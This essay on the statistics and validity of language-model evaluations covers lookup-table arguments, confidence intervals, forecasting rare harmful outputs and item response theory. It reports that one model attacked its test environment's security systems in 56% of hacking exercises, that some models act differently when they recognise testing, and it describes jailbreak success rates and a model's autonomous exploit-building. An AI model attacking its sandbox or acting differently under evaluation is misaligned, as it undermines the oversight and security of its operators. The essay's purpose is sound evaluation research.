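Shieber's formula puts the chance that an incapable machine passes at no more than about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300, Shieber prints 1 in 10^10, but the formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) The true chances are much smaller. This is not quite the same as the chance that a machine which has passed is incapable.

Shieber's argument does not depend on the exact cut-offs. It requires only a gap between the score that would show a lack of capacity and the score a competent person would get. Someone who thinks a general capacity requires sensible replies in 80% of conversations can raise the pass mark and hold more conversations.

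### Why the table runs out of room

The second step uses the difference between the conversations a judge holds and those she could have held. Suppose she can make any of ten remarks at each of 30 turns, which gives 10^30 possible conversations. A machine built with advance knowledge of the thousand conversations she would hold would need only 30,000 stored replies. But if she chooses her remarks at random, a table of replies must cover a large share of the 10^30 conversations to do well. Even at one byte per reply, the table would take up about a billion billion terabytes, and one more turn would make it ten times larger.

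So the storage needed for a table that covers only the conversations a judge actually holds grows steadily with their number, while the storage needed to cover every conversation she could hold grows exponentially with their length. According to the dartboard argument, a machine that does well on a random sample of the possible conversations would almost certainly do well on a large share of the rest, and a table that did so would have to be impossibly large.

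To find out how long a conversation has to be, Shieber estimates how much information the universe can hold. He takes the smallest volume that physics seems to allow for storing one bit, which gives about 10^105 bits in a cubic metre. He multiplies this by a generous estimate of the volume of the universe, 10^79 cubic metres, to get 10^184 bits, then rounds up to 10^200. English text carries about one bit per character, so the number of likely texts doubles with each character. The number passes 10^200 after roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate.

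The result hardly depends on how much information the universe can hold. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the judge would need only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk. Block suggested that infinitely divisible matter might store his table in a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides, and that this limit lowers the estimate for the universe to about 10^120 bits.

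One minute is enough, even though simple chatbots have fooled people for longer, because those people weren't choosing at random from everything they could have said. But Shieber's minute is only long enough to exclude a machine that has memorised a reply to *every* possible remark. The storage argument doesn't exclude Block's hybrid machine, which has a fairly small table and some tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. It also doesn't exclude another of his examples, a computer that imitates you by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. This computer would not need exponentially more storage for a longer conversation, and Block thinks it would arguably not be intelligent either.

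Shieber explicitly claims only to have answered Block's argument from the table. He doesn't claim to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and he leaves open that some other argument might succeed. For the narrower question of whether a machine *can* respond sensibly, the most important part of his argument is its first step, which doesn't depend on any view about intelligence.

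### What the reply needs from a language model's judge

A language model is far smaller than the universe, so the storage argument applies to it more easily. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B hold about 6.5 trillion bits, or roughly 2^43. By Shieber's measure, a table of that size could cover every likely conversation only up to about 43 characters, or nine words. So such a model is not looking up the whole conversation when it talks at length about unpredictable topics.

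The difficulty is that people's questions are often predictable. A great many of them, including the questions in published tests, appear in the training text in some form along with their answers. A model doesn't need a complete table to do well on those questions. Addition shows how much the choice of questions matters:

| Sums | Pairs of numbers | Storage for all the answers | Compared with the weights |
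| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit | 8,100 | About 60,000 bits | Fits 100 million times over |
| Eight-digit | 8.1 × 10^15 | About 2 × 10^17 bits | More than 30,000 times too large |

A model could get a perfect score on two-digit sums by using a stored table of answers. If it gets three-quarters of randomly chosen eight-digit sums right, it can't be relying on stored answers to those sums. It must be using a more compact method, and the rules of addition are the obvious candidate. But a shortcut that works for most sums would also be compact, so the tester still has to look for kinds of sum on which a shortcut might fail, such as those with long chains of carrying.

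Conversations are harder to draw at random than eight-digit numbers. Shieber's formula assumes that the judge samples evenly from all possible sequences of remarks, which no person can do. In practice, the result applies to the kind of conversation the judge tends to choose, so a judge who asks only about famous novels will learn how the model talks about famous novels. She can do better by including details that no training text could contain, such as an invented family with its own history, and asking questions that depend on several of those details. Shieber also notes that a judge who adapts her questions to earlier answers may expose a weak machine faster.

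The questions also have to stay secret until the test, like the verifier's coin toss. Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asked the questions, because an outsider can't know whether the prover saw them in advance. He compares this to a "cooked demo", in which a developer demonstrates a program with a line of conversation it was built to handle. A published transcript of a model's answers has the same weakness, and so does a published test once its questions get into training data, as the Tübingen pairs did.

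A judge also has to be sure who is answering. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters. A product that searches the web can similarly pass on an answer it finds on a page. This may be what a user wants, but it is weak evidence about what the model can do alone.

Finally, the judge has to recognise a sensible answer. This is trivial in the game with the diagrams, because the verifier already knows how the coin fell, and a calculator can check sums. It is much harder when an answer seems to draw on more knowledge of the subject than the judge has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the judge's skill among the things that determine how much evidence a pass provides. This skill is especially important with language models, because their training favours text that people find convincing.

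Asking more questions doesn't make up for a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model gives sensible answers half the time, and the judge accepts all of these and half of the bad ones. She will record about 75% of the answers as sensible, which is Shieber's pass mark. A slightly more gullible judge will almost always pass the model, and asking more questions makes this more certain. A test of medical advice therefore needs judges who can spot bad medical advice.

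## What a sample of responses can establish

What a score establishes depends on how the tester drew the responses, even if every response was graded accurately. A tester collecting 1,000 responses could ask "What is 23 + 34?" 1,000 times, or ask 1,000 different sums once each. Repeating one question would give a precise estimate of the probability of a right answer in that context, but very little evidence about any other. Asking different sums would give a good estimate of the average probability over sums like those in the test. But with only one answer to each, the tester couldn't tell whether the model gets every sum right most of the time or gets most sums right every time.

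### A respondent whose memory is wiped

Repeated draws are a problem when the respondent is a person, because later answers depend on earlier ones. Psychologists treat a test score as the sum of a stable true score and a random error caused by things like a headache on the day. They define the true score as the average over endless repetitions of the test. Averaging repeated measurements works in astronomy, where one measurement of a star does not affect the next. But Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) point out in *Functional Thought Experiments* that people learn, get tired and become familiar with a test.

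In their 1968 textbook on mental testing, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer repeatedly asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question each time. Mr. Brown isn't sure how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The probability that he says yes is the share of yes answers in the long run. Nobody could run this experiment. Borsboom and colleagues argue that most applied statistics relies on a similar fiction, because truly independent observations of the same thing don't exist.

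A tester can come close to drawing independent samples from a language model's response distribution. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so each new conversation that begins with the same text gives a new draw from the same distribution. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), researchers gave models psychological questionnaires in repeated runs, with no training or feedback between runs. Within each run, however, they asked the questions one after another, so the answers may not be independent if earlier ones stayed in the conversation.

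The comparison with Mr. Brown can fail in other ways. A product that stores notes about its users between conversations has not had its memory wiped. A developer may replace the weights or hidden instructions during a test. Under greedy decoding, twenty draws in the same context provide no more information than one.

### Twenty draws in one context

Suppose a tester asks a model the same question in twenty new conversations, under pure sampling, and gets the right answer 18 times. The best single estimate of the probability of a right answer is 18/20, or 0.90, but models with quite different probabilities could have produced the same result. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.683 to 0.988. If the true probability were at the lower end, the model would get 18 or more right only about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the model would get 18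 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time. If many testers used this method, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

The interval applies to that context only, and not to the same sum in a story about apples.

Reports on language models mostly use a simpler formula, which takes the observed share p of n responses and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. With few draws it can give absurd results, as it does here:

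| Method | 18 right out of 20 | 20 right out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual formula | 0.77 to 1.03 | 1 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 1 |
| Bayesian | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.999 |

For 18 right answers out of 20, the usual formula gives a 95% interval that extends to 1.03, which is impossible for a probability. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) chose true accuracies at random, simulated test results from them, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. On tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too cautious and recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the usual formula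 for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely. For 18 out of 20, the choice among these three makes little difference.

### A hundred questions

Most tests contain many questions, and chance then affects the results through both the tester's choice of questions and the model's responses to them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these two sources of chance.

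Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, each of which the model answers correctly with probability 0.9, and 50 hard ones, each of which it answers correctly with probability 0.3. Its mean success rate is 0.6. The variance between questions is the average squared distance of these probabilities from 0.6, which is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within a question comes from randomly sampling the response. For a question with success probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, or 0.15 on average.

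With n questions and K draws for each, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed score and the true mean) is

SE = √((variance between + variance within / K) / n)

| Questions | Draws for each | Responses | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | No limit | No limit | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

Repeating the questions reduces only the part of the error that comes from random draws. The standard error cannot fall below 0.030 however often the tester repeats the same 100 questions, because another 100 questions might have included more easy ones. A tester who can collect 1,000 responses will get a much more precise estimate by asking 1,000 questions once each. Treating ten draws on each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.015, less than half the correct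 figure.

All this assumes that the tester wants to know about questions *like* the ones in the test. A tester who cares only about these 100 questions can ignore the variance between them, and the standard error is then 0.039 with one draw each and 0.012 with ten. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) calls accuracy on the test's own questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on questions like them generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case one is probably better on the test's questions, but the test hasn't shown that it would be better on new ones of the same kind.

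Two tests with the same average score can need different changes to make that score more precise. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument test, the models' results on the table test were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from one question to another. Adding questions would therefore help relatively more on the table test, and repeating questions would help relatively more on the argument test.

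Adding questions helps less when the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Bowyer and colleagues say this adjustment becomes unreliable on small tests, where they prefer a Bayesian model of the groups.

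Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers does not solve the problem. Suppose each of the 100 questions is a true-or-false question that the model answers with one token. Under greedy decoding, the model would always get the easy half right and the hard half wrong. Its mean success would then be 0.5, not 0.6, and the standard error would be 0.050 however often the tester repeated the questions. Miller advises testers to leave the temperature alone and, where the answer is a single token, to read its probability directly. This removes the variance within questions without repeated sampling, so the standard error is 0.030.

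A tester who wants to compare two models should give both the same questions and analyze the difference between their scores on each question. If both models have the success probabilities in the example and the same half of the questions is hard for both, the standard error of the difference is 0.055. It would be 0.069 if the tester had used a separate set of questions for each model.

### No occurrence in 300 draws

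Finding no dangerous answers in a sample doesn't show that a model never gives them. Suppose a model gives none in 300 independent draws. If the true rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300, which equals 5% when r is 0.0099. A rate of up to about 1% is therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, and at that rate a million uses would produce nearly 10,000 dangerous answers. The usual formula is misleading here because it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which would mean that the danger is certainly absent.

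The true rate may well be far lower, or even zero, but the 300 draws can't establish that. As a rule of thumb, n draws without an occurrence are consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would therefore take about three million draws without an occurrence.

OpenAI published a result of this kind about GPT-6 Astra, one of its models, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its testers gave models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and watched whether a model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the exercise. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of runs, which matters a great deal for what the zero means:

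| Runs without an attempt | Highest rate still open |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten runs with no attempts would be enough to show that Astra differs from the earlier model, since a model with a rate of 56% would make no attempt in only about one of every 3,700 sets of ten runs. That result would still not show that such attempts are rare. OpenAI says the figures describe behaviour under the test conditions, not in normal use.

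### Forecasting rare responses from small samples

The same post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking. That average could mean that every request gets through 8.5% of the time, or that 8.5% of the requests always get through and the rest never do. Sending the same request again helps only in the first case, where ten tries would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. To predict what will happen when very many people use a model, a tester needs to know how the probability of getting through varies across contexts, particularly how high it gets in the worst ones.

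Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict those worst contexts from a small sample. They start from the observation that a request that produced no harmful response still had some probability of producing one. Counting harmful responses can't show whether that probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion. Their method has five steps.

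1. Collect a sample of contexts, such as 1,000 requests for dangerous information, from the same source as the requests the model will receive in use.
2. For each context, find the probability p that a response shows the behaviour, either from the token probabilities of one particular harmful text or by drawing many responses and counting.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p.
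4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of contexts that score at least as high against each score, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the scale of use. For 100,000 requests, find the score that only one context in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For many distributions, the largest of a great many draws follows the Gumbel distribution, and the plot in step 4 is then nearly straight at its upper end. Other patterns are possible, so applying this one to language models is an assumption that has to be checked against data.

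This invented example extrapolates from two points instead of ten. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22. Going from the top 1% of requests to the top 0.1% raises the score by about 0.41, and the method assumes that each further tenfold narrowing adds the same amount.

| Number of requests | Score of the worst | Probability for the worst | Source |
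| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | Forecast |

A tester who drew one response to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly not have seen the harmful text. Yet the model is forecast to produce it about once in sixty tries on the worst of 100,000 requests.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, both now superseded, and the corresponding models from before the later training. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text. They compared their method with a simpler one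 that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability in the worst context | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of contexts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
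| Chance of at least one occurrence in all | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 means that a typical forecast for the worst context was off by a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely. When the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all their settings. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

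The direction of the errors also matters, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The new method is therefore better for safety purposes, but still far from precise.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured a whole response type instead of one exact text. They drew 100 or more responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained an important keyword. The average error for the worst context was 0.17 orders of magnitude. For subjects where no request in a sample of 100 had worked more than half the time, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The smaller error is encouraging, but these probabilities were larger and therefore easier to estimate.

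Unlike the 3/n rule, the forecasts assume a particular shape for the distribution, but they estimate the risk instead of only giving an upper limit. Since each forecast depends on only ten contexts, a few unusual requests can change it a lot. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require sending that many.

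### What the formulas assume

These calculations all assume, in some form, that the draws are independent, the scorer is right, and the test questions are a random sample from the contexts that matter.

Collecting each response in a new conversation mostly ensures that the responses are independent, but the verdicts on them can still depend on one another. Testers often use a second language model as the judge and give it many answers in one batch. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes such judges with a statistical model in which each verdict can depend on the earlier ones in the batch. The statistical model predicted how often one verdict would follow another in 100 new batches, and 34 of the 36 measured frequencies fell inside the predicted ranges. If verdicts do depend on one another, 300 of them contain less information than 300 independent ones. Testers can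 shuffle the answers and average over several batches, or give the judge one answer at a time.

A filter's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a filter recognises only half of all dangerous answers, finding none in 300 answers leaves open a rate of up to about 2%, compared with 1% for a filter that catches them all. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, it will flag about three answers in 300 even when none are dangerous.

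The third assumption is the least secure. Miller starts by assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. This makes the formulas convenient to derive, but test makers rarely draw their questions from any defined population. Voudouris and colleagues describe benchmarks as convenience samples, meaning that their makers used questions that were easy to get. A confidence interval doesn't account for this, so a score of 90% with a margin of one point can be a precise estimate for the wrong population of questions.

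Better questions usually cost more to produce, so tests that use them tend to be smaller. Bowyer and colleagues mention a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced lawyers had to label, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. The large, cheap tests tend to consist of things like school science questions, which are a poor match for most real uses. So the usual formula often works best for the tests whose questions least represent real use.

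Balancing easy, medium and hard questions by their apparent difficulty doesn't guarantee a sample that is balanced for a language model either. NIST estimated how hard each question on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, was for 22 models, and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

A public test can also stop representing new cases if the model was trained on it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included material from the test, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws. The new version gives better evidence about unfamiliar flaws, but with only 20 items, the choice of interval matters.

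Real use also changes over time. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their requests to a model's responses, and that people find new uses for models as the models improve. Some models can also recognise signs of testing and respond differently. Asking more test questions of the same kind would not correct this.

Official guidance on these problems is still fairly new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft open for comment until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, does not cover how to interpret results. In its work on statistical models, NIST asks testers to at least state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. Readers can then judge whether the test questions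 resemble the contexts they care about.

### Why successes and failures count differently

For a claim about one fixed context or one product as released, the formulas treat successes and failures alike. Eighteen successes in twenty draws support a high probability of success just as strongly as eighteen failures would support a low one. But a claim about ability usually allows the background conditions to vary. As with Harding and Sharadin's protocol, success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to support the claim that a model can do something, while the claim that it cannot also covers every set that nobody has tried.

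A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before testing, that a model has some ability. If it lacks the ability, it has only a 1% chance of seeming to succeed, because the test has good controls against luck, memorization and outside help. If it has the ability, its chance of success depends on how well the tester elicits it through the choice of prompts, tools and further training discussed earlier.

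| Chance that testing reveals the ability, if it is there | Probability of ability after a success | Probability of ability after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 30% | 97% | 41% |

Poor elicitation hardly weakens the evidence from a success, but it makes a failure almost no evidence at all. If a model fails despite good elicitation, it probably lacks the ability. A tester who reports that a model cannot do something therefore also needs evidence that the elicitation was good. For example, the tester could show that the same methods brought out a similar ability in a model known to have it.

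A few successes establish less about how reliably a model succeeds. Three successes in three attempts give a 95% interval for the success rate from about 0.29 to 1, so the model might still fail most of the time. This uncertainty matters a great deal when a model gives medical advice, but less when someone uses it to attack a computer system, because failed attempts may do the attacker little harm and the attacker can see at once which attempt worked.

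OpenAI's statements about Astra in the summer of 2026 show how a company's conclusion can change as such evidence accumulates. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws at all levels of severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

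On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. This means that preliminary tests had gone well enough that the company could no longer defend the claim that Astra couldn't do these things, but it does not claim that Astra could. Because failures are weak evidence of inability, this conclusion is much easier to reach than a positive one. A company could say the same about almost any model it had barely tested, so the phrase is informative only together with the strong results behind it. OpenAI still responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary.

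On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to receive this designation. According to the company, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. During the test with 20 recent flaws, it found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

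Successes like these are strong evidence of ability. Nobody finds a working attack by luck, and Astra could hardly have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. Scoring takes little judgement because an attack either works or doesn't. OpenAI also tested a version with fewer restrictions than the one it planned to release publicly, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do.

These are still OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI does not report in the post how many attempts the successes took or how much the experts who led the assessments contributed. The threshold also refers to "many" well-protected systems, whereas the successes described in detail concern a browser and an operating system. Two successes are enough to show that a model can sometimes break into systems of this kind, but concluding that it can break into many others means generalizing from a small sample of targets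 that OpenAI did not choose at random.

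## Measuring ability as a property of the model

A tester can sample questions carefully, calculate the right interval and still not know what the score measures. Voudouris and colleagues object to the usual practice of treating a benchmark score as a measurement of a model's ability. Their example is a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. To explain their objection, they imagine people with no theory of heat trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea.

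### Tea at 62.5%

These people collect eight indicators: several glass tubes, each marked at one point and filled with an unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate, and the hands of two volunteers. They dip each indicator in the tea and record whether the liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the volunteer flinches. Five of the eight respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

The number is somewhat useful, because hotter tea would set off more indicators. But it also depends on which indicators are in the collection. If we add four more pieces of chocolate and they all melt, nine of twelve indicators respond and the reading rises to 75%, although the tea is no hotter. And once every indicator responds, the reading stays at 100% however hot the tea gets.

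An average score also doesn't show how success varies with the demands of the task. If a test has equal numbers of sums of each length from one digit to eight, a model that gets every sum of up to five digits right and every longer one wrong scores 62.5%. So does a model that gets 62.5% right at each length. Only the first is useful for adding up a shopping bill, because the second gets more than a third of even the shortest sums wrong, though the second does get some eight-digit sums right.

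The objection doesn't apply to every average. Jaster defines an ability as a share of successes, so an average over a random sample of the relevant sums estimates the right kind of quantity, though few benchmarks are such samples.

### Construct validity

The tea reading lacks what psychologists call construct validity. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. We can judge a mathematics test's construct validity by whether it covers all the important parts of mathematics, predicts how people do later, and agrees more closely with other mathematics tests than with tests of something else.

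In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmarks for language models meet such standards. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

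| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of the 445 |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Contested definitions, which are often found for terms like "harmlessness", made up 47.8% of the total. Many benchmarks also relied on questions that were easy to obtain: 12.3% used only such questions and another 27.0% used some, although elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total for both groups. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would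 do on similar problems with larger numbers.

The percentages are rough, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test.

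Validity also depends on what people conclude from a score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, though its questions have probably leaked into training data. They are more doubtful about using the same scores to measure "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

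### The Rasch model

A more sophisticated approach is to estimate how hard each question is and how able each model is at the same time. Psychologists call this item response theory. Its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives every test-taker an ability *a* and every question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is

P = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

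A statistical program looks at who got which questions right and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit best.

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Ability 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of success at difficulty 0, because e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. At difficulty 2 its chance is 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The log odds of success are ability minus difficulty, a − b.

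With the Rasch model, unlike with an average, models don't all have to answer the same questions to be compared. Two models might each get half their questions right, one on questions of difficulty 0 and the other on questions of difficulty 2. Their averages are equal, but the second has a higher ability under the Rasch model.

When all the models answer the same questions, the Rasch model gives the same ability to any two with the same number of right answers, whichever questions those were. So it would rate the two models that scored 62.5% on sums as equally able, even though they are good at different things. The formula assumes that models can't differ in this way, because it makes the more able model more likely to succeed on *every* question. A tester can check that assumption, and it would clearly fail here.

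### Difficulty inferred from failures

Voudouris and colleagues object that most uses of item response theory on AI are circular. A question counts as difficult because models failed it, and a model counts as able because it succeeded where others failed. Neither the difficulty score nor the ability score is based on an account of what makes a question hard. Two questions of equal difficulty may require different skills, and nobody can use the scores to write a new question of a chosen difficulty.

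"Circular" is a little strong, because a tester can use the fitted numbers to make predictions that can turn out false, such as by estimating a model's ability from half of the questions and predicting its results on the other half. But the charge is fair as a complaint about explanation. Saying that models fail a question because it has difficulty 2 only repeats that they fail it.

Their other objection is that the estimates depend on which models the tester included, whereas a model's ability can't depend on that. One form of this dependence is harmless. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the program has to fix the zero point somehow, and it often sets the average ability to zero. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. If the tester adds two models with abilities of 2 and 3 on the same scale, the average becomes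 1, so the program subtracts 1 from every ability and difficulty. The third model's ability drops from 1 to 0, but its chance on each question stays the same.

The choice of models can also change which questions look harder, which is a more serious problem. Imagine that one kind of model gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 30% of trivia questions right, and another kind does the reverse. If the tester includes nine models of the first kind and one of the second, the average success rate is 84% on arithmetic and 36% on trivia, so trivia looks harder. With nine of the second kind and one of the first, arithmetic looks harder. Changing the zero point can't reconcile the two sets of difficulties, because their order is reversed.

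### Shared questions and theories of difficulty

Psychometricians have long had a remedy for shifting scales, because schools give different exams to different pupils every year. They include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in each exam. In the example above, an anchor item with difficulty 0 in the first analysis would have difficulty −1 in the second. The tester would then add 1 to all the numbers in the second analysis, and the third model's ability would again be 1.

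Anchor items work only if they are equally hard for both groups relative to the other questions. Psychometricians test for this and drop questions that fail, which would expose the problem with arithmetic and trivia but not solve it. Anchor items also have to be reused, so their answers can get into a language model's training data. If they do, newer models will answer them correctly more often than their recorded difficulty implies, and the tester will overestimate the models' ability.

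The other reply is to predict difficulty from a theory. Voudouris and colleagues accept that psychologists often do this, and they criticize uses of the method that don't. Their example is a memory test in which people remember a list of items while dealing with distractors presented between them. Theory predicts that the test will be harder when the distractors are the same items in a different order than when they are in the same order. The experimenter can then control a cause of difficulty and use the statistics to measure its effect.

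The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, replaces each question's separate difficulty with a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of operations the question requires. Voudouris and colleagues note that this extension can make predictions about questions nobody has tried.

### A cause or a summary

Even a good fit doesn't show whether the ability in the formula is something real in the language model or only a convenient summary of its scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) points out that the mathematics alone doesn't settle this question for latent variables, which are quantities that researchers infer from responses. But it argues that the usual way of using latent variable models makes sense only if the variable exists independently of the measurements and causes the responses, as the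 heat of the tea causes several indicators to respond at once.

Socioeconomic status is a contrasting case. It is a useful index that researchers calculate from income, education and occupation. A pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status, but nobody thinks the status caused the pay rise.

Borsboom and colleagues also warn that a variable can account for differences between people without describing a process inside any of them. This seems especially relevant to language models. Models with more training tend to do better at both mathematics and history, so a single ability will fit their scores quite well. Yet any one model may use largely separate mechanisms for the two subjects. A developer could test this by training one model further on mathematics alone. If its mathematics improved and its history did not, a single ability would describe that model poorly, however well it summarised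 the differences between models.

A summary is often enough for ranking models. Predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar questions, or after someone changes it, requires knowing more about what produces its responses. Voudouris and colleagues want the causes to be explicit from the start, though they don't think a cause has to be a single number.

### A response function for arithmetic

Their alternative is to estimate the response function from task features that the tester measures beforehand. The tester chooses a system to test, proposes features that might affect success, measures them in each question without looking at the model's results, and then varies them to see how the probability of success changes.

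Voudouris and colleagues give no numbers for their arithmetic example of steps, digits and carries, but we can invent some. A tester might find that a model's log odds of a right answer are

6 − 0.5 × steps − 0.3 × digits − 0.6 × carries

| Sum | Steps | Digits | Carries | Log odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 + 34 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| Four four-digit numbers | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
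| Two eight-digit numbers | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Two eight-digit numbers | 1 | 8 | 7 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Two twelve-digit numbers | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

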